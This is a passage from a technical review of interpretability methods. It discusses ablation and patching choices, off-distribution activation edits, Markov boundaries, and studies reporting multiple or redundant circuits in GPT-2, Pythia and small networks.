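In tests of three common techniques, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. The techniques were adding the average difference between two classes' activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching learned directions.

Leaving the natural range is not always harmful. If later layers ignore the difference, or if the edited activations stay on the intended side of every decision boundary, conclusions about the output may be unaffected. Grant and colleagues describe two cases that are more serious:

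- The edit may activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In one of their constructed examples, an edit changes the predicted class as intended, but only through a unit that natural members of that class never activate.
- The edit may have no visible effect in one context but change the answer in another. In a second example, a context signal normally has to exceed 1 to change the prediction. After the edit, 0.75 is enough.

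The unit ReLU(B − A) in the first version of the either-or network is a hidden pathway that preserves the output when A is ablated. The network can therefore produce the output without A, but B does not help produce it on ordinary inputs. Whether it matters that ablation puts the network in an unnatural state depends on which of these claims is being tested.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the directions to patch. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of properties and penalise the edited activations for differing from that average. In a Llama-based language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. In a simulated task with ten classes, the penalty cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes.

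They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that they tested the version aimed at specific directions only in simple simulations. The penalty also cannot help when A and B are exact copies, because there are no natural states with A = 1 and B = 0 to average.

An engineer can avoid the problem by editing both copies, A and B, at once. If both take their values from an input with u = 0, the result is A = B = 0 with C = 1, a combination that already occurs whenever u = 0 and v = 1. This tests whether the output depends on the pair without leaving the support, but it can't show which of the two it depends on.

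### Choosing the replacement value

The usual kinds of ablation differ in how natural the replacement value is for the edited unit, but none guarantees that the value fits with the other activations.

| Method | Replacement | Does the unit ever take this value? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Not always | The size and direction of the change vary by input |
| Mean ablation | Average over a set of inputs | Not always | Keeps whatever is constant across the set |
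| Resampling | Value from a random other input | Yes | Noisy, and may change nothing |
| Patching | Value from a chosen other input | Yes | The result depends on the choice |

Ahmad and colleagues put all four on one scale. For a pair of inputs with opposite answers, let m be the midpoint of the unit's two natural values and Δ the other input's value minus the current one. Setting the unit to v then corresponds to a dose of

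λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 gives the unit the value for the opposite answer.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, with a mean of 4. Let an intervention's dose be the factor by which it multiplies the activation's deviation from that mean. On a true statement, zero ablation has a dose of −4, which pushes the activation far past its value for a false statement. On a false statement, the dose is +4, which exaggerates the original signal instead of removing it. Setting the activation to its mean gives a dose of 0 in both cases. Zero ablation makes more sense for sparse autoencoder features, which are normally off.

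Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because later parts of a model may rely on a unit's average value, and because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with the same template but unrelated names, to remove information about the names while keeping the grammar. However, the mean may be a value that never occurs. Mueller cites two neurons whose joint values lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, where no values occur.

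Resampling avoids this but needs many repetitions. In the proxy network, a random replacement for A equals the original value half the time, and then it changes nothing. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts and still saw large differences between individual prompts. Patching from a chosen input is usually the best way to test equivalent activations, because the engineer can make sure that the replacement differs from the original and take the values for the whole group from the same input.

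### A sequence of tests

Researchers often describe the results of such edits too strongly. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the method had established. A common mistake is to patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and call the set "the" mechanism. The patch shows only that changing the set is enough to change the behaviour. Other components might also be able to produce it, and the model might not need this set at all. Joshi and colleagues recommend noising to test necessity and denoising to test sufficiency.

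Equivalent activations call for a longer sequence. Markov boundaries are useful here, because activations that replace each other in different boundaries are natural candidates for joint removal. This partly answers Mueller's question about where to look for overdetermined causes. For each such group:

1. Edit each member alone. If the output changes, that member is necessary on this input.
2. Edit all the members together, with values from the same input. If the output changes, the group is necessary, even if no single member is.
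3. Keep the others edited and restore each member alone. If the output fully recovers, that member is sufficient, given the rest of the network. If it recovers partly, the member contributes.
4. Repeat the tests on new inputs and with other replacement values. The claims extend only to the conditions tested.

Applied to the three networks on the input u = v = 1, with C left alone, the sequence gives a different result for each:

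| Network | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Necessary and sufficient | No effect found | Necessary and sufficient |
| Either-or | Sufficient, not necessary | Sufficient, not necessary | Necessary and sufficient |
| Averaging | Contributing | Contributing | Necessary and sufficient |

For a pair, the third step requires no new runs, because restoring A after removing both is the same as removing only B. Larger groups do require new runs. Suppose there are three copies and any one is enough. Removing one or two copies has no effect, but restoring any one after removing all three brings the output back.

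A group of k members takes at most 2k + 1 edited runs per input, compared with 2ᵏ for testing every subset. With ten members, that is 21 runs instead of 1,024. But if the output needs any two of three units, neither removing just one nor restoring just one has an effect. The engineer then learns from the sequence that the group is necessary, but has to test pairs to learn what each member does.

The groups may also be incomplete, because recordings don't reveal dormant backups. If the output stays the same after the joint edit, the group may be irrelevant, or something outside it may have taken over. Gong and colleagues' method can help distinguish these two cases by measuring which other components matter more once the group is removed.

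Finding no effect also doesn't prove that there is none, because B might matter on untested inputs or only after some other component has failed. In the proxy network, we know B has no effect because no path leads from it to the output. In a densely connected network, the claim that B has no effect must be limited to the tested inputs and edits.

The most useful new inputs are those on which supposedly equivalent activations differ without any editing. If a rare prompt produces A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, the output is 1 in the proxy and either-or networks and 0.5 in the averaging network. If another produces A = 0, B = 1 and C = 1, the output is 0 in the proxy network, 1 in the either-or network and 0.5 in the averaging network. These two prompts distinguish all three networks. Because the network reaches both states by itself, the result cannot come from an unnatural edit.

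## How often networks contain several sufficient sets

The small networks in the earlier examples have several Markov boundaries by design. Most of the evidence on whether trained networks also have several comes from research on circuits and groups of neurons. Researchers have often found very different subgraphs or groups that pass the same test. However, these tests change the network, while a Markov boundary concerns the information in the activations when the network runs without intervention, so the number of circuits found need not equal the number of Markov boundaries.

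### Three kinds of sufficiency

A set of activations can be sufficient in several senses. A Markov blanket determines the output in the recordings, while a circuit reproduces the output when everything else is ablated. Experiments on groups of neurons usually show only that changing the group is enough to change the output.

These tests can give different results even in the original four-activation network, Y = ReLU(A + C − 1). In the last column below, the input is u = v = 1 and the patched values come from u = v = 0.

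| Set | Determines Y in the recordings? | Reproduces Y with the other activations at zero? | Changes Y from 1 to 0 when patched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | yes | yes | yes |
| B and C | yes | no | yes |
| A | no | no | yes |
| C | no | no | yes |
| B | no | no | no |

The set {B, C} is a Markov boundary but fails as a circuit, because the output is always 0 without A. Changing A or C alone can change the output, although neither determines it by itself. If B were not a candidate, {A, C} would be the only boundary, and changing either A or C could still change the output. So finding two non-overlapping sets that can each change the output is not evidence of two boundaries.

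A circuit test identifies a Markov blanket in one case, when an investigator keeps some of the activations in a complete layer, fixes the others at constant values, and gets the original output on every input. The constants carry no information about the input, so the kept activations alone determine the output. This argument fails if the replacement values come from a prompt chosen to match the current one, because those values may carry information about it. It also fails for most published circuits, because they span many layers. Ablating early components changes what later ones compute, so activations in the isolated circuit can differ from those recorded in the full network.

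### Counting every explanation in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to test every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed the parity of two bits. They ran each of its subgraphs on its own, and 85 computed parity perfectly.

They then tried to explain each circuit as a combination of logic gates by assigning every unit a gate consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. One reason is that a unit's activations can fit more than one gate. For example, a unit that adds two bits has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does.

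They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for units that matched its intermediate steps when patched. Both algorithms they tried on this network had perfect matches, in 159 arrangements altogether.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

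These figures overstate the number of minimal circuits because they count every perfect circuit, including those made by adding a harmless connection to another perfect circuit. They also do not include Markov boundaries, which would be easy to list in such a network because a layer of three units has only eight subsets.

### Nearly separate subgraphs in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small. Their main test was the task described earlier, in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. They treated the model as a graph with about 32,500 edges, and used gradient descent to decide which edges to keep. The other edges passed on zeros. To find a subgraph different from an earlier one, they minimised

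L = L_fidelity + λ₁ · L_sparsity + λ₂ · L_completeness + λ₃ · L_overlap.

The first term favours subgraphs that perform the task on their own, the sparsity term favours small ones, and the completeness term favours those whose removal damages the task. The overlap term penalises edges that belong to the earlier subgraph. The weights λ₁ to λ₃ set the strength of each penalty.

| | Subgraph 1 | Subgraph 2 |
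|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the subgraph alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the subgraph | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tests of grammar and code completion, pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies between 91% and 100%.

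The overlap is much higher, at 64%, if we count attention-head parts and MLPs instead of the edges between them. But each subgraph uses around 70% of these components, so two random selections of that size would overlap by about 54%.

Chen and colleagues argue that both subgraphs are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their results show that each subgraph can perform the task when the rest of the model is disabled, but they don't show that the intact model uses both. In the last row of the table, removing the first subgraph leaves 1,193 of the second subgraph's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does slightly worse than chance. This is hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Either the second subgraph needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the remaining 30,000 or so edges interfere with it.

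The definition of success also matters. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts on which GPT-2 prefers the correct name, so "the answer is correct" is constant across the dataset and its Markov boundary is empty. A search for an informative boundary would need a target that varies across prompts, such as the name itself.

### A shared core of eleven edges

Chen and colleagues repeated their search for subgraphs twenty times, penalising overlap with earlier results. The subgraphs had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 edges appeared in all twenty. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core.

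But the eleven edges alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and twenty random subgraphs of this size would almost certainly share no edges. Most of the other 900 or so edges in each subgraph must therefore contribute little to accuracy. Two large Markov blankets can likewise have few members in common and still contain the same boundary, because adding activations to a blanket produces another blanket. To show that there are different minimal sets, one would have to remove the superfluous members from each blanket before comparing them.

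Chen and colleagues searched within the eleven edges and found a path of three that achieved 86.7% accuracy alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to attention head L10H7, then to the output. The path affects what the head copies but not where it attends, so the head should average over the whole prompt. In these sentences the wrong name occurs twice and the correct one once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would usually leave the correct name ahead.

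The three-edge path probably works this way. The original study of this task found that L10H7 attends to the correct name in the intact model and lowers its score. If the path does work this way, then in isolation it gets the right answer from a head that normally lowers that answer's score. A subgraph can therefore be sufficient in isolation without showing how the complete model produces its answer.

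Chen and colleagues also removed these edges from the full model. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. They correctly conclude that no single edge is indispensable, but removing edges one at a time hides the model's dependence on the group, as in the earlier example where an output needs any two of three units. If the edges mattered only as links in one path, removing one would lower accuracy as much as removing two, so they must also affect the answer through other paths.

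When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of prompts. When they split the prompts by the order of the names, they found sparse subgraphs that worked well on each group without these edges. As with Markov boundaries, a component may be necessary for a mixture of inputs but not for any one group within it.

### Whether the method creates the effect

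The low overlap may come from zero ablation, which can put a network into states it never normally reaches, or from the search itself. Experiments with two other search methods by Chen and colleagues help to separate these explanations. One method, ACDC, goes through edges one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the output. The researchers varied only the order in which it visited attention heads. The other, Edge Pruning, learns which edges to keep, and they varied its random seed.

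| Method | Replacement for removed edges | Goal | Edges in every circuit, as a share of edges in any |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Values from another prompt | Match all output probabilities | 29% |
| ACDC | Zero | Match all output probabilities | 4% |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | Give the correct answer | 5% |
| Edge Pruning | Values from another prompt | Match all output probabilities | 29% |

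Zero ablation greatly reduces the overlap between the circuits ACDC finds, but it can't fully explain low overlap, because Edge Pruning finds equally dissimilar circuits without it. The choice of output also matters, because more circuits can qualify if they only have to produce the right answer than if they have to match every probability. A coarser output can also have smaller Markov blankets.

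Random variation in the search also accounts for part of the difference. Without an overlap penalty, two runs of the original method with different random seeds shared only 18.5% of their edges on the name task. The penalty reduced this to 4.1%. A search with such a penalty can show that dissimilar subgraphs exist, but not that the model relies on them, because with so many possible subgraphs the search might construct a solution that the model doesn't use. Repeating the search on a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did for flexible recodings, would test this.

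The effect appears in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2. Twenty penalised searches per task found subgraphs that shared between 0.05% and 1.1% of their edges. But their average accuracy ranged from 80% to 93%, so the evidence that each one is sufficient is weaker.

### The superposition argument

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. A transformer adds up the contributions of its components, which they call linear superposition. If there are more possible subgraphs than distinguishable totals, two subgraphs must have nearly the same total. When the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, such a small difference does not change it.

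The proof makes strong assumptions. It leaves out normalisation layers and assumes that edge contributions add linearly, even after nearly all the edges are removed. It also assumes that each subgraph's scores stay close to the full model's, but the counting argument shows only that two subgraphs resemble each other. The main theorem assumes that two matching sets with low overlap exist, and a separate lemma gives conditions under which the counting argument guarantees them.

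Those conditions are difficult to meet. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge per attention head or MLP, which gives 156 edges for GPT-2 small and at most 2¹⁵⁶ subgraphs. The two subgraphs must match on every prompt, and each prompt at least doubles the number of totals the counting argument must allow for, so the guarantee cannot cover 156 or more prompts. The graph in the experiments has many more edges, which raises this limit, but the other assumptions remain. The argument makes multiple circuits plausible but does not show that GPT-2 must have them.

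### Groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied smaller groups in much more detail. Yavuz began with a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Since removing 18 random neurons did not change the answer, the demonstration shows that this group affects it, but not whether every neuron in the group does.

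Yavuz wrote questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the intermediate step. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

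| Model | Questions whose answer the full group changes | Of these, questions where two non-overlapping subsets each change it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

An answer counted as changed when the intermediate answer's first token scored higher than the final answer's first token. Random groups of 12 neurons never changed the answer. The smallest subset that changed it had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. Yavuz did not check the non-overlapping subsets by having the models write out their answers.

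These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the correct answer's lead by 1 point, and the lead is 4.5 points. Any five neurons are then enough to change the answer, which gives 792 minimal subsets, many pairs of which do not overlap. If the lead is 6.5 points instead, the neurons work the same way, but changing the answer takes seven of them, and any two sets of seven share at least two members.

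The measurements are broadly consistent with this explanation. A sum of individual effects accounted for a median of 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets in the three models. Non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the correct answer led by less than 4 points, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. This comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the results. The questions and models also differed in ways other than the size of the lead.

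Another of Yavuz's experiments examined a group of 12 neurons that passed the usual causal tests but appeared to contain no information about the questions. Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons had a similar effect on rephrased questions and reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

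But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The activations hardly varied between questions (their typical deviation was 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53). The answer depended on a nearly constant signal, which zero ablation removed. A constant activation can't belong to a Markov boundary because it carries no information about which answer the model will give, so these neurons are nearly the opposite of proxies.

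### Different circuits, same computation

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats dissimilar subgraphs as different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar observations. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.

Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a model reads a sequence of unrelated words, sees the beginning of the sequence again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with words of similar frequency. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits extracted for the same frequency range.

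The differences had little effect on performance. Edges that appeared in circuits for only one set of words improved accuracy on other sets 81% to 97% as much as on their own set. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges shared by all five did much worse, recovering only 14% in the largest model. An intersection across many runs, like the eleven edges in GPT-2, can thus understate how much the circuits have in common.

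They repeated the main tests on a subject-verb agreement task and got similar results. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components in six of the models. In these models, circuits for different rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the components specific to one rule did not help with the other.

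These results are good evidence that the models don't use separate mechanisms for common and rare words, but weaker evidence that each model has only one mechanism for copying. If a model had two redundant mechanisms that each worked for all words, a circuit based on either one would pass the transfer tests. The control experiment doesn't address this case, because each of its rules applies to different inputs.

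The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues ask whether different subgraphs can perform the same task, while Makou and colleagues ask whether different inputs require different computations. The answer to the second question can also be yes. Rai and colleagues found that, for many variants of a single task, the circuit found for one variant did not work well on another, although they treat the resulting groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, not as established mechanisms.

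Deciding whether two subgraphs contain the same mechanism requires a definition of "the same". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test for equivalence, they create variants of each model by changing components that don't affect the task, then check whether a model's internal representations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other model.

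They tried the test on transformers built to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The score averaged 0.43 among four algorithms based on sorting, but 0.01 between these and two based on counting. The same test could be applied to Chen and colleagues' subgraphs, with each treated as a separate model. This would compare what they compute more directly than counting shared edges does.

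### Components and neurons give different answers

How stable a circuit appears also depends on whether its units are whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or individual neurons. Li and Subramani selected the highest-scoring 10% of units for each example, then defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this for both kinds of unit, with two scoring methods, on six tasks and five models.

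| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 78% to 89% | 4% to 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 27 to 29 points |

Component circuits are consistent across examples but not specific to a task, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. Sparse autoencoder features gave results similar to those for neurons in preliminary tests on one model. Component circuits may appear consistent partly because every task needs certain general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLPs.

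Two circuits can use many of the same components but differ in their edges or neurons. Makou and colleagues found that the edges shared by all their circuits seemed up to 85 percentage points more accurate when every other outgoing edge of the same components was also kept. A study that compares components can therefore report one stable circuit where a study that compares edges reports many, which helps to reconcile the other findings.

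Neuron circuits may be inconsistent because different examples need different neurons or because the scores are noisy, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show that neurons are interchangeable. The two scoring methods' component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, less than the 56% overlap between different tasks' circuits under one of the methods. A circuit for a single example also has no corresponding Markov boundary, because the output doesn't vary within one example.

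These studies show that several circuits commonly pass the same test in the networks studied so far, but none measures how often a trained network's output has several Markov boundaries. One could measure this by recording a complete layer on many prompts, choosing a fixed class of predictors and a loss threshold, and running a uniqueness test such as Algorithm 2. Joint edits to the activations that replace one another would then show how many are proxies and how many reflect redundancy in the network.

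### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider whether having many valid explanations is a problem. They suggest that an explanation used to predict or control a network only has to be good enough for that purpose. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

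Uniqueness matters more if the purpose is to understand how the network works. Two explanations that place different algorithms in the same units can't both be complete accounts of what those units do. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation will solve this, since it would mean rejecting a very different explanation because it has one extra unit. They suggest either combining several kinds of evidence or using stricter tests that also require a reason for leaving components out.

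Only their argument about prediction, not the one about control, applies to Markov boundaries. The algorithms they matched to a network had already passed intervention tests, but a Markov boundary need not have passed any and may contain a proxy.

Even when every alternative is causal, someone who wants to control a network may need to know about more than one of them. Knowing about either A or B is enough to switch on the output of the either-or network when C is on, but switching it off reliably requires knowing about both.
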